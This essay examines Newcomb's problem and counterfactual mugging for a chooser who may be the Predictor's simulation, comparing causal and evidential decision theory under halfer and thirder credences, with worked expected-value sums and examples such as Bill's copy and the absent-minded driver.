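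Few people are certain about any theory of consciousness, and a little uncertainty is enough for CDT to recommend taking one box. Suppose you know that the Predictor simulates people, and you think the simulation is conscious only if functionalism is true. The calculation is then the same as for somebody who suspects that the Predictor runs simulations. CDT recommends one box to a halfer who gives functionalism a probability above about 0.2%. For a thirder the threshold is 0.1%, because there are twice as many conscious choosers if functionalism is true.

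The best-known argument for being that sure is John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who follows a program's instructions by hand and produces good answers in Chinese without understanding the language. He concluded that a computer running the program would not understand Chinese either. Neal accepts the common reply that the person and the room together form a system that understands Chinese. He adds that the story is more fantastic than it sounds, because a computer is at least a billion times faster than a person working by hand. He doubts that we can know what would be going on in the head of somebody who could work that fast.

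Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether you should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves or functions, which would avoid the question of consciousness. If so, and you believe that the forecast will match your act, perhaps you should treat the forecast as an exact copy of yourself and give some credence to being an entity in the Predictor's mind, even if the Predictor never literally simulated you. A causal decision theorist would then have a reason to take one box even from a Predictor that works from notes on scratch paper.

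That is a large step, though, because self-locating credence is usually divided among beings who might be having your present experience. If the notes have no experience, it is hard to say what you would be unsure about when wondering whether you were the notes. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* gives the suggestion some support by arguing that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. But people who think zombies are possible already accept that no test could distinguish a being with experience from one without it.

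Matching your behaviour in a single choice is also too easy, because everybody who takes one box matches you in that. Neal makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people must separately decide whether to cooperate. Lewis had regarded each prisoner as a rough simulation of the other. Neal replies that if one embezzler's choice is a good guide to her partner's, it is an equally good guide to that of any other embezzler of the same type, so it isn't a forecast of the partner in particular. To pick out *you*, a process would have to match you across a wide range of situations. Such a process might well count as a mind on a functionalist view, and then we would not need the suggestion.

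Even for a functionalist, whether you could be the simulation depends on how much of you it includes. If the simulated chooser never wonders whether it is a simulation, you can rule out being it as soon as you wonder. But a Predictor that left out this thought couldn't reliably predict anybody whose choice depends on it, including people who take one box because of the simulation argument.

Neal's argument needs only a close copy of a person, and quantum physics may rule out an exact one. However, Neal notes that a Predictor could exactly duplicate an AI running on a digital computer, run the duplicate on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings, and have a perfect forecast before the original began to deliberate. He does not regard this as the standard Newcomb problem, which is about what humans should do, and he is not sure that the right choice for an AI would be the same.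 It is unclear whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce two, then a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also produce two, and if they produce one, it is unclear whether a barely visible difference in the colour of the surroundings would be enough to create a second.

### What the simulated chooser wants

If you are the simulation, the Predictor will presumably switch you off soon after you choose, so you will never spend any of the money. If you also don't care what happens to the real chooser, EDT still recommends taking one box, but the causal calculation no longer includes the million. On causal grounds, taking one box then means a 50% chance of forgoing $1,000, so it is worse by $500 on average.

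Very little concern for the real chooser is enough to reverse this. Suppose that, if you are the simulation, you value a dollar for the real chooser at a fraction c of what a dollar of your own would be worth to you if you were real. If you think you are equally likely to be either, taking one box is better when c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so c only has to be above 0.001.

Neal thinks complete indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated chooser has almost exactly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent, because it requires a special concern for "me" that doesn't extend to people who closely resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so somebody with this attitude should not care about her future self either. All the effects of a decision lie in the future, so an egoist who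 didn't care about her future self would have no reason to decide anything.

An egoist can reasonably answer that she cares about her future self because that person will grow out of who she is now, not because they are alike. The real and simulated choosers both grew out of the person the Predictor scanned, and neither grew out of the other, so they are more like siblings than like earlier and later stages of one life. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes a case that tests for this attitude. A machine "faxes" you to Mars by sending a complete description of you, another machine builds a duplicate from it, and somebody then painlessly shoots the original. A person who would refuse to travel this way, however good the duplicate, seems to care about continuing and not only about there being somebody just like her. Such a person could care about her own future and still be indifferent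 to the real chooser. Her attitude may be unusual, but Neal's argument doesn't show that it is incoherent.

The simulated chooser's motives are harder to settle because Neal stipulates that participants do not care what other participants receive. If the simulated chooser regards the real one as another participant, she cannot care about the million under this rule. To care about it, she has to regard the real chooser's money as her own, which the egoist refuses to do.

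Some goals avoid this difficulty, however. Neal gave the example in 2006 of someone who intended all along to give the money to a worthy charity. The simulated chooser then wants the charity to have the million as much as the real one does, and neither cares which of them collects it. The same is true of any goal you can describe without the word "I". The simulation argument is therefore strongest for altruists, and weakest for people who want the money for themselves and would not step into the fax machine.

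### Whether the doubt breaks the rules

Neal's own statement of the rules gives some support to the two-boxer's objection that this doubt changes the problem. Under those rules, your evidence that the boxes are already filled must be so strong that you ignore the possibility of a mistake, and someone who wonders whether she is the simulation is still considering that possibility.

A storyteller can make it true that the boxes are full or empty, but it is harder to make a character justified in being sure of it, because that depends on what else she knows. If she knows that the Predictor is right 9,999 times in 10,000, and that it could only be this accurate by simulating people, then she knows that somebody else has all her evidence and is wrong about the boxes. If the storyteller declares that the character feels certain anyway, we are asking what it is rational to do given an unreasonable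 belief.

The critic could instead stipulate that the Predictor uses no conscious simulation and leave its method unexplained. That is a legitimate thought experiment, and CDT recommends two boxes in it. Neal would object that we have little reason to trust our intuitions about a mechanism nobody can describe. The critic has a stronger case with a Predictor that bases its predictions on categories and is right 77% of the time. There the evidence favors taking one box while the causal facts favor taking two, and the causal decision theorist can't appeal to a simulation to answer the charge that he ends up poorer. Neal accepts this, so he defends two-boxing in that case on its own merits.

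Neal sets aside the more radical doubt that, if somebody can simulate you this well, there may be no real chooser and no money. Nothing would then depend on what you do, so this possibility gives you no reason to prefer either act. It would affect the causal verdict only if it left you thinking you were at least a thousand times more likely to be the real chooser than to be a simulation whose choice sets the forecast.

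The Predictor might try to remove the doubt by telling you that the simulation is over and you are the real chooser. If it never lies, it did not tell the simulated chooser this, so you can be sure you are real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But the Predictor based its forecast on a simulated chooser who did not hear the announcement, and who may have taken one box because she was unsure whether she was real. If she did, you get $1,001,000 by taking both, and the forecast was wrong. To simulate your reaction to the announcement, the Predictor would have to make the same announcement to the simulated chooser. It would then be lying to her, and you could no longer trust the announcement that you are real.

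## Counterfactual mugging when you may be the simulation

In counterfactual mugging, the Predictor starts by telling you that the coin fell tails. To simulate your reaction, it has to tell the simulated chooser the same thing, even when it is false.

If the coin falls heads, the Predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid $100 on tails. To find out, it makes a copy of you, tells the copy that the coin fell tails, explains the arrangement and asks for the $100. The real you gets $10,000 if the copy pays and nothing if it refuses. If the coin falls tails, there is no prize to award and so nothing to forecast, and the Predictor asks the real you for $100 without making a copy.

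The real chooser is told that the coin fell tails after it does, but the simulated chooser is told the same thing after it falls heads. If you can't tell which of them you are, the announcement doesn't show you how the coin fell. Both CDT and EDT recommended refusing to pay because you knew that the coin had fallen tails, and you no longer know that.

Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* made this argument in the comments. One wrote that the person in the Predictor's head has been offered a deal any rational man would accept, "and I am that man". Another described paying as a chance to move $100 from a simulation about to end to the real world, where it becomes a much larger sum.

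### The causal sum

Only two cases are possible for somebody who hears "tails", and neither act dominates:

| | You are real (the coin fell tails) | You are simulated (the coin fell heads) |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | −$100 | The real you gets $10,000 |
| You refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Advantage of paying | −$100 | +$10,000 |

The $100 that a simulated chooser hands over isn't real money, so it doesn't appear in the table. If s is your credence that you are the simulated chooser, a causal decision theorist computes:

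advantage of paying = s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100

Exactly one person hears "tails" in each world, so for a thirder the odds stay even and s is 1/2:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Nesov got the same figure for the policy of paying, calculated before the toss. The two calculations agree because a thirder who has heard "tails" assigns heads the same probability as she did before the toss.

A halfer who counts only the people who hear "tails" also arrives at 1/2. But a halfer may think that the real you in the heads world should count as well, since that is somebody you might have turned out to be. The heads world then contains two people, who get a credence of 1/4 each, while the real chooser in the tails world gets the full 1/2. Hearing "tails" tells you that you are not the real person in the heads world. That leaves 1/4 for the simulated chooser against 1/2 for the real one, so s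 is 1/3:

1/3 × $10,000 − 2/3 × $100 ≈ $3,267

The commenters had trouble with this step. One wrote the correct expression for the value of paying, but got 2 when solving for the probability of being the emulation, because the equations had the probabilities adding up to 0. If they add up to 1, as they should, the equations have no single solution, because they don't specify how to divide credence among several versions of yourself. Another commenter gave 1/3 each to the simulated chooser, the real one after heads and the real one after tails. This gave a loss of $200/3 against a gain of $10,000/3, which again nets $3,267, but for a different reason. This commenter supposed that the Predictor leaves the simulation running, and so counted the simulated chooser's $100 as a loss too.

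The exact credence matters little, because paying is better whenever s is above 1 in 101, or just under 1%. A thirder should pay if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the Predictor simulates people, and a halfer of the second kind should pay if she thinks the chance is above 2%. These thresholds are ten times as high as in Newcomb's problem, because the prize here is a hundred times the cost rather than a thousand.

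The timing of the Predictor's simulation makes some difference. The commenter who claimed to be "that man" imagined it happening before the toss. A simulated chooser then hears "tails" however the coin later falls, so you could be any of three people: the simulated chooser before heads, the simulated chooser before tails, or the real chooser after tails. Both the thirder and the second kind of halfer assign each a probability of 1/3. Paying gains $10,000 in the first position, gains nothing in the second because no prize is on offer, and costs $100 in the third, so it is worth $3,300 on average.

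For a thirder, the figure is smaller because more people now hear "tails", 1.5 on average. Multiplying $3,300 by 1.5 gives $4,950, the advance value of the policy. Cooper and colleagues cite a proof by Piccione and Rubinstein that explains this agreement. It shows that when all the copies are exact, a causal decision theorist who uses thirding can always endorse the policy that looked best in advance.

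One commenter suspected that s should be higher than any of these rules allow, because a Predictor with a perfect simulation can learn your answer without asking the real you. Being asked would therefore suggest that you are the simulation. Another replied that the Predictor might have committed to asking the real person to prevent this reasoning. The argument is weaker in the version where the Predictor simulates you only after heads, because after tails it has run no simulation and can get its $100 only by asking you.

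### Why EDT pays too

An evidential decision theorist who may be the simulated chooser pays, because the coin may have landed heads, in which case her paying means the real her gets $10,000.

Her sum is the same as the causal one, $4,950 for a thirder. In Newcomb's problem it was about twice as large because she also counted the other chooser's act. When the Predictor simulates you only after heads, the two choosers never exist in the same world. The real you in the heads world has nothing to choose, so your act is not evidence about anyone else's payment.

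If the simulation comes before the toss, EDT and CDT assign slightly different values to paying. A simulated chooser who pays has evidence that the real chooser will also pay if the coin lands tails. With a nearly perfect Predictor, EDT therefore counts the $100 loss in two of the three positions, and paying is worth about $3,267 to a thirder, compared with $3,300 under CDT.

### Who benefits from paying

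The possibility of being simulated also changes who gets the prize. In the original problem, you would be paying to benefit a possible self who saw heads and doesn't exist. If you are the simulated chooser, the coin did land heads, and the person who gets the $10,000 exists. So you can have a reason to pay even if you don't care about people who merely might have existed.

As in Newcomb's problem, paying makes sense only if you care about the real you. If your credence is evenly divided between being real and being simulated, a dollar for the real chooser has to be worth more to you than one cent of your own. One commenter on Nesov's post first said that even if the visible universe were only a simulation, the commenter had no reason to care about "my" utility in some other one. After hearing that paying would then have a real chance of benefiting somebody outside the simulation, the commenter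 agreed to pay, but only out of concern for other people, and still doubted that somebody without that concern would win by paying. That seems right for the simulated chooser. A person who cares only about her own future should act as though she were real, and she should then refuse under both CDT and EDT.

### The false announcement

This reasoning requires the Predictor to tell somebody something false, which Nesov's wording seems to rule out. He calls the Predictor "absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", and says that nothing else in reality will happen differently as a result of what you do. Neither is true for the simulated chooser, because she hears that the coin fell tails when it fell heads, and her answer decides whether somebody gets $10,000. If the Predictor never lies to anybody, hearing "tails" proves that the coin fell tails, and CDT and EDT refuse to pay.

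When the Predictor tells the simulated chooser that the coin fell tails, she would take "the coin" to mean the one that determines who gets the money. Defending the statement as true because a simulated coin fell tails in the simulated room is the sort of word-twisting that Nesov rules out.

If the simulated chooser is conscious and believes the announcement, deceiving her seems to count as lying. One might reply that the Predictor isn't telling anyone anything when it runs a simulation, just as a novelist doesn't lie when a character does. That would be a good answer if the simulation were not conscious, but then you could be sure that you weren't the simulation, and the argument for paying would fail anyway.

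A better defence is to ask how you know that the Predictor is honest. Presumably you have heard about its record or watched it keep its promises, but all of that evidence comes from its dealings with real people. A Predictor could always be honest with them and still lie to every simulated chooser it creates, since no simulated chooser survives to report the lie. The simulated chooser also remembers the same record and finds it just as convincing as you do. So your evidence supports the belief that the Predictor is honest with real people, but you can't use it to work out whether you are one of them.

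Whoever poses the problem can simply insist that you know the coin landed as the Predictor says, just as they can insist in Newcomb's problem that you know the boxes are already filled. The insistence is more damaging in counterfactual mugging, because the Predictor's word is your only evidence about the coin and its honesty is one of the problem's main assumptions. A one-boxer who doubts that the boxes are full is doubting the timing of the forecast, which is a minor detail in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

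Nesov's comments on his post also suggest that the simulation argument addresses a different question from the one he meant to ask. He said he designed the puzzle so that what he considered the correct decision would look like losing. When a reader asked about his postscript on many worlds, he said it was there to remove the excuse that another real you receives the money. The simulation argument supplies another excuse of the same kind. It gives you a good reason to pay if you are unsure how the coin fell, but leaves open whether you should pay if you are sure it fell tails.

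### A Predictor that makes no copy

Nesov says only that the Predictor "can compute the counterfactual truth", which doesn't require a simulation. When a commenter objected that the Predictor would be creating and murdering copies of people, someone suggested in reply that it could work out just the decision, without any computation that matters morally. It might only have to check which decision theory you follow.

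If you know that the Predictor works like this, the real chooser is the only person who ever hears "tails". Your credence that you are simulated is then zero, paying is worth −$100, and CDT and EDT both recommend refusing again. (An updateless chooser still pays, for reasons that don't involve simulations.) One commenter on Nesov's post argued that you should pay if you aren't sure whether you are the simulation, but keep your money if the Predictor is a "wannabe" that guesses from what you have written online. Another said they would pay if any one of several conditions held, including a chance that they were simulated. With all of those conditions ruled out, they were inclined to refuse, but were uneasy about it because they had agreed that anyone who knew of the deal beforehand should commit to paying.

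The simulation argument is weaker in counterfactual mugging than in Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor, where Neal could argue that such accuracy requires a simulation. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy in advance at any accuracy above 50.5%, which a Predictor could reach by sorting people into categories. You can therefore face a counterfactual mugging with no reason to think that anyone has simulated you. But refusing on these grounds requires high confidence that the Predictor makes no conscious copy. A thirder who cares about the real chooser has to be at least 99% sure of this.

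### Bill's copy

CDT and EDT have so far agreed about when to pay, but they disagree in an example from a forum discussion. The Predictor makes its forecast without creating a conscious copy of you. If the coin lands heads, however, your friend Bill runs a conscious copy of you and gives it exactly the experience you would have had on tails, with the Predictor announcing the result and asking for $100. Bill is penniless, and nothing he or the copy does affects the Predictor or the money.

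When you hear "tails", you now have to wonder whether you are Bill's copy. A thirder thinks that this is as likely as not. If you are real, paying costs $100, and if you are Bill's copy, it has no effect at all, because the Predictor isn't watching. The causal sum is:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50

So CDT recommends refusing to pay. The example was addressed to someone who had been defending the simulation argument, and who gave the same answer with a larger sum at stake.

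An evidential decision theorist reasons differently. If she is Bill's copy, the coin fell heads, and the Predictor has made a forecast about somebody who thinks exactly as she does. Should she pay, a perfect Predictor will have forecast payment, and the real her gets $10,000. Should she refuse, the real her gets nothing. It makes no difference to her that her own payment does not bring this about:

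0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

She pays, as she would if the Predictor had made the copy itself. But she now relies on the correlation between her act and the forecast, so she pays only if the Predictor's accuracy is above 50.5%.

A second version of the example, by the same author, has no copies. On heads, Bill collects whatever winnings you are due and visits you disguised as the Predictor. He says that the coin fell tails and asks for $100. If you pay, he gives it back together with your winnings. If you refuse, a perfect Predictor will have foreseen it, and Bill has no winnings to give you. You know that everybody in this version is flesh and blood, but you can't tell whether you are talking to the Predictor or to Bill.

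This is almost Newcomb's problem, with Bill's pocket as the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist pays, for the same expected gain of $4,950. A causal decision theorist refuses. She reasons that the winnings are either already in Bill's pocket or not, and that if they are, he would presumably hand them over even if she refused. Paying therefore gains her nothing on heads and costs her $100 on tails, so its expected value is −$50.

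The possibility that you are a simulation is therefore not a complete reason to pay under either theory. A causal decision theorist pays only if she thinks she might be the simulation whose answer the Predictor uses. If somebody else is running the simulation, or the Predictor is running it for another purpose, she keeps her money. An evidential decision theorist needs only to be unsure that the coin fell tails, and a friend in a mask can create that doubt as well as a computer simulation can.

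The evidential decision theorist was always willing to commit to paying until she learned the result of the toss, and Bill's scheme keeps her from learning it. Anyone who already accepts her reasoning in Newcomb's problem therefore has no new reason to reject it here. Critics of EDT may still find it absurd that Bill could make it rational to pay, since he has no influence on anything. If they reject her reasoning in Newcomb's problem, they will think that Bill has tricked her out of $50.

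### When you can see the million

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent and you can see $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other. Under both CDT and EDT, it is ordinarily rational to take both boxes. But suppose the Predictor first simulated you in front of two full boxes, and put the million in the real box only if the simulated chooser left the $1,000. The simulated chooser also saw a million dollars, before the Predictor had decided whether to fill the real box.

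If you are the simulated chooser and you take one box, the real chooser finds the million and leaves with at least that much. If you take both, the real chooser finds the large box empty and presumably takes both for $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by at least $999,000 if you are simulated, and worse by $1,000 if you are real. With even odds, the causal advantage of taking one box is at least:

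0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

A chooser who sees the million may have a better than even chance of being the simulation. A simulated chooser always sees it, but a real one sees it only if the simulated one took one box. Suppose she is sure that people who think like her take both boxes. She should then conclude that no real person like her sees a full box, so she must be the simulation and should take one box. If she is instead sure that people like her take one box, the odds are even, and she should still take one. Cooper and colleagues allow for this kind of dependence by calculating the chance of being in each position from the agent's own policy.

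EDT also switches to one box, and by a wider margin. In the ordinary problem, Neal could assume that your decision is no evidence about which chooser you are, but that assumption fails when you can see the money. If the two choosers always decide alike, a real person who is about to take both boxes would have found the large one empty. Taking both is therefore evidence that you are the simulation and that the real you will leave with $1,000, while taking one is evidence that the real you will leave with $1,000,000. This gives one-boxing an evidential advantage of $999,000.

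The Predictor doesn't have to say anything false in this version, so a rule that it never lies would not rule out that you are the simulation. You have to doubt what you see, which most people would find harder than doubting a stranger's report about a coin. Counting the notes in the box can't remove the doubt, because the simulated chooser could count them too and get the same total. But if you know that the Predictor only sorted you into a category, you have no such reason to doubt that the million is there, and both theories tell you to take both boxes.

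## How the number and accuracy of simulations affect the choice

The case for taking one box assumed a Predictor that simulates every chooser exactly once and acts on the result. If the Predictor instead simulates only some choosers, or simulates each one several times, halfing and thirding can disagree about how likely you are to be a simulation. This disagreement rarely changes the decision when the prize is a million dollars, but it can when the prize is smaller.

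### A Predictor that simulates half the time

Cooper and colleagues model a Predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you. If it simulates you, it fills the opaque box only if the simulated chooser takes one box. If it doesn't, it fills the box at random. A one-boxer therefore finds the box full 75% of the time, and a two-boxer 25% of the time.

Someone facing the boxes could be the simulated chooser, the real chooser in a game with a simulation, or the real chooser in a game without one. These positions come up equally often, so a thirder gives each a probability of 1/3. A halfer gives 1/2 to the game without a simulation and 1/4 to each of the other two positions.

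A causal decision theorist then weighs the large prize (call it P), which she secures if she is simulated, against the $1,000 she gives up if she is real:

- thirding: 1/3 × P − 2/3 × $1,000, which is positive when P is above $2,000
- halfing: 1/4 × P − 3/4 × $1,000, which is positive when P is above $3,000

Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × P and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × P + $1,000, so one-boxing is the better policy when P is above $2,000. A causal decision theorist who uses thirding switches to one-boxing at exactly that point, but one who uses halfing does not. If P is $2,500, for example, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625, yet the halfer takes both boxes.

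For an evidential decision theorist, by contrast, the halfer's calculation matches the one made in advance. If the Predictor simulated her, she expects the other chooser to do as she does, so one-boxing brings the real chooser P instead of $1,000. If it didn't, one-boxing costs $1,000. A halfer thinks these two cases equally likely, so she calculates the expected gain from one-boxing as 1/2 × P − $1,000. A thirder gives probability 2/3 to the game with a simulation, so she calculates it as 2/3 × P − $1,000 and takes one box whenever P is above $1,500. At $1,750 that is a mistake by the standard of the advance calculation, since two-boxing is worth $1,437.50 and one-boxing $1,312.50.

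| | Takes one box when the prize is above | Advantage of one box at $2,500 | Advantage of one box at $1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy judged in advance | $2,000 | +$250 | −$125 |
| CDT with thirding | $2,000 | +$167 | −$83 |
| CDT with halfing | $3,000 | −$125 | −$313 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,500 | +$667 | +$167 |
| EDT with halfing | $2,000 | +$250 | −$125 |

EDT with thirding goes wrong by counting the benefit twice. Thirding gives a game with a simulation double weight because it has two choosers, and EDT then credits each chooser with the combined effect of both their acts. The result is $1,458 for one-boxers and $1,292 for two-boxers. These figures are correct if they mean the amount the real chooser in each chooser's game receives, averaged over choosers instead of games. But that average counts the money from every game with a simulation twice. Averaged over games, one-boxing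 leaves the real choosers, who collect the money, $125 worse off.

The mismatched pairs' choices also depend on a detail that doesn't affect anyone's payoff, namely whether the Predictor skips half its simulations or runs them all and ignores half. If the Predictor simulates everybody but throws away half the results and fills those boxes at random, it is still right 75% of the time. Every game now has two choosers, so halfers and thirders both assign probability 1/2 to being simulated, and all four combinations switch to one box at $2,000. With $2,500 in play, a causal halfer would therefore take one box from this Predictor but both boxes from one that skips half its simulations. Cooper and colleagues note that you can always add an ignored simulation to such a model, and they prove that CDT with thirding allows the same policies whichever version you use.

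### Which credences go with which theory

The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Part of the argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. A 2024 LessWrong post, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, describes the Dutch book against an evidential thirder.

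On Sunday, before the Sleeping Beauty experiment starts, somebody offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. (The bookmaker adds a few pennies to make each bet slightly favourable.) She accepts the Sunday bet because the coin is fair. When she wakes, she gives tails a credence of 2/3, and expects that if the coin fell tails she will accept on both days and win $10:

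2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0

She accepts because of the pennies. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she loses $5 either way. An evidential halfer turns down the waking bet, which she values at −$5. A causal thirder also turns it down, because she counts only the $5 she could win on this waking and values the bet at −$3.33. Causal halfers turn it down too, but they accept a different set of losing bets.

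Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the double counting even when it doesn't lead to a certain loss. In his example, you think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a 99% reliable calculator tells you that it is. Christiano thinks you should bet as if the statement were 99% likely. But suppose a hundred people reason alike, care only about their total winnings, and each consult such a calculator. About 99 of them see "true" if the statement is true, and about one does if it is false. An evidential thirder who sees "true" is 99% confident. She also reckons that 99 people win by betting as she does if the statement is true, while only one loses if it is false, so she would risk up to $9,801 to win $1.

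*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an evidential thirder bets like this but denies that it is irrational. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she must decide with the beliefs she has on waking, and the author sees no reason for her to care how that decision combines with an earlier one. He compares this to refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging when you had no chance to commit.

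The comparison is imperfect because somebody who refuses to pay after tails has learned how the coin fell, whereas every chooser in the $1,750 game sees the same boxes however the Predictor's coin lands. An evidential thirder could therefore have predicted exactly what she would believe and do in that game, and she would have paid up to $125 beforehand to stop herself.

The author's better argument is that beliefs about a coin shouldn't depend on one's theory of choice. If Briggs is right, someone who switched from CDT to EDT would also have to change her estimate of how the coin landed. She might have to change it again if she stopped caring about the other people in her position, because the double counting arises only for someone who values their winnings as well as her own. It is hard to think of another subject on which a change of values should change one's view of the facts. An evidential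 decision theorist who accepts this point but still dislikes the bets can keep her credences and choose whole policies in advance, as an updateless chooser does, so that her self-locating credence doesn't affect what she does.

Halfing doesn't always protect an evidential decision theorist from exploitation. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs bets that exploit her whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The argument depends on her act being evidence about what she does on wakings where she has different but symmetrical information, such as seeing something red on one day and something blue on the other. Still, the usual pairings to study have become CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats these pairings,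 with a form of halfing for EDT, as the two natural alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance.

### Two simulations and a bad bet

The forum discussion that produced Bill's copy also contains a version of counterfactual mugging that nobody should want to play. The Predictor asks for $101 on tails, and on heads it gives you only $100, if it predicts that you would have paid. A policy of paying loses 50 cents a game on average. But suppose the Predictor runs two simulations of you after heads. A thirder who hears "tails" now thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she is simulated, and she might reason that paying is worth:

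2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

The person who proposed the game took this to show that you can't base decisions on counting simulations, because anyone who played repeatedly would lose more and more money. The reply was that the sum credits each copy with winning the whole $100, when one copy can't do that alone. Suppose the Predictor awards the prize only if both copies pay. Then your payment achieves something only if the other copy pays too. If p is the probability that it does, a causal thirder should value paying at:

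2/3 × p × $100 − 1/3 × $101

This is $33 if she is sure the other copy pays, so she pays, and −$33.67 if she is sure it refuses, so she refuses. The copies reason as she does, so either expectation is self-confirming. Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if it still looks best to somebody who expects to follow it. Paying and refusing are both ratifiable here, although only refusing is best beforehand. Paying with a probability of 0.505, at which she is indifferent between paying and refusing, is also ratifiable, but it is the worst policy of all, with an average loss of $12.75.

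An evidential thirder pays, because she makes the mistaken calculation above and doesn't hold any other copy's choice fixed. An evidential halfer who counts only the people who hear "tails" refuses, since she values paying at −$0.50. A causal halfer who counts the same way also refuses, but she is right only by luck. She would still refuse if the Predictor consulted only one of the two copies, chosen in advance, and offered $150, even though paying would then gain $24.50 a game. A causal thirder pays in that game but refuses if the prize returns to $100.

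When both copies have to pay, an agent can also miss out on a good deal. With Nesov's original stakes of $100 and $10,000, a causal thirder can refuse if she is sure that the other copy refuses. But she has to be almost certain, because paying is better if she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that the other copy pays.

### Why the best policy is always allowed

In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein showed that CDT with thirding always allows the best policy. Their result originally concerned people who can't remember whether they have already faced the same decision.

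To see why it holds, suppose you pay with probability p and raise that probability by a tiny amount, ε. You become slightly more likely to pay each time you face the choice. The chance that this changes what you do twice in the same game is around ε², which is small enough to ignore. You can therefore find the effect on the policy's value by working out what one payment in each position would cause if everything else stayed the same, multiplying by the number of times you can expect to be in that position, and adding the results. Thirding's credences are these expected numbers divided by their total, so the causal thirder's sum is the slope of the policy's value divided by the expected number of choosers.

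In the two-copy game, the value of paying with probability p is 50p² − 50.5p dollars, and its slope is 100p − 50.5. Dividing the slope by 1.5, the average number of choosers in the game, gives the causal thirder's sum.

A causal thirder who expects to follow the best policy has no reason to deviate, because no small change can improve on it. But she also has no reason to deviate if she expects to follow a policy that is only a local maximum, or one at a local minimum where the value curve is flat. In the two-copy game, the value is $0 for somebody who never pays, falls to −$12.75 for somebody who pays with probability 0.505, and rises to −$0.50 for somebody who always pays. Somebody who expects always to pay can see that paying slightly less often would make her worse off, and CDT never requires her to compare always paying with never paying.

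The best-known example of forgetting is the absent-minded driver, who passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second, and 1 if he takes neither. His best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which earns 4/3 on average. Under this policy he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so a thirder's credences are 3/5 for being at the first and 2/5 for the second. Compared with turning off, driving on gains him 2 on average at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. Weighted by those credences, the gain and loss are equal, so he has no reason to change his policy. A causal halfer would have credence 2/3 in being at the first exit and so would prefer to drive on for certain, which earns only 1.

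Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. An agent who can randomise therefore always has some policy to settle on. Choosing among several is harder for a causal decision theorist. She could work out in advance which policy is best and assume that her copies will do the same, but then she is choosing on the basis of the advance calculation, and her self-locating credence only has to be compatible with that choice.

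### Three simulations and a majority vote

Neal found a case in which the best policy is to leave the decision partly to chance. A Predictor that can't measure a brain perfectly might add some randomness to its simulation, run it three times, and predict the majority choice. Neal ignores differences caused by distraction or confusion and considers only people who randomise on purpose. Each of them, real or simulated, takes one box with probability p.

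At least two of the three simulated choosers then take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real chooser expects to receive:

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.999833, so the best policy is to take both boxes roughly one time in 6,000. This policy pays an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. The real chooser gains an average of 17 cents from the transparent box but loses about eight cents because two simulated choosers occasionally take both boxes in the same game.

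The individual choosers would agree to this policy. Each thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she is real and a 3/4 chance that she is simulated. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulated choosers disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore:

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

This sum is zero at the best value of p. That value is also stable, because the sum becomes negative if a chooser leans further towards taking one box and positive if they lean the other way. Causal and evidential decision theorists get the same answer because Neal assumes that you learn about the other choosers from the probability you adopt, not from the outcome of your randomising.

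If everybody were certain to take one box, no single simulated chooser could change the forecast, so a causal decision theorist would want to take both. The majority vote brings back some of the original argument for two-boxing, but only enough to justify taking both boxes once in 6,000 games. The same formula is negative when p is zero, so a chooser who is sure that everybody else takes both boxes should take both too. Always taking both boxes is also ratifiable, but it is worth only $1,000. She can avoid it only if she thinks each of the others has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking one box.

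Neal thinks the eight cents refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always make the same choice. They do refute the claim that the choices must match, but someone who identifies with all four choosers can reply that they share a policy, which includes occasionally taking the second box.

### Predictors that are not simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask how far Piccione and Rubinstein's result extends when nobody simulates you. In their general setting, the world contains "dependants", such as predictors or twins, whose behaviour varies with your policy according to a dependence function. For the 75% accurate Predictor, this function is a straight line, because if you take one box with probability p, the Predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. They ask whether some reasonable set of self-locating beliefs will always lead CDT to allow the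 best policy.

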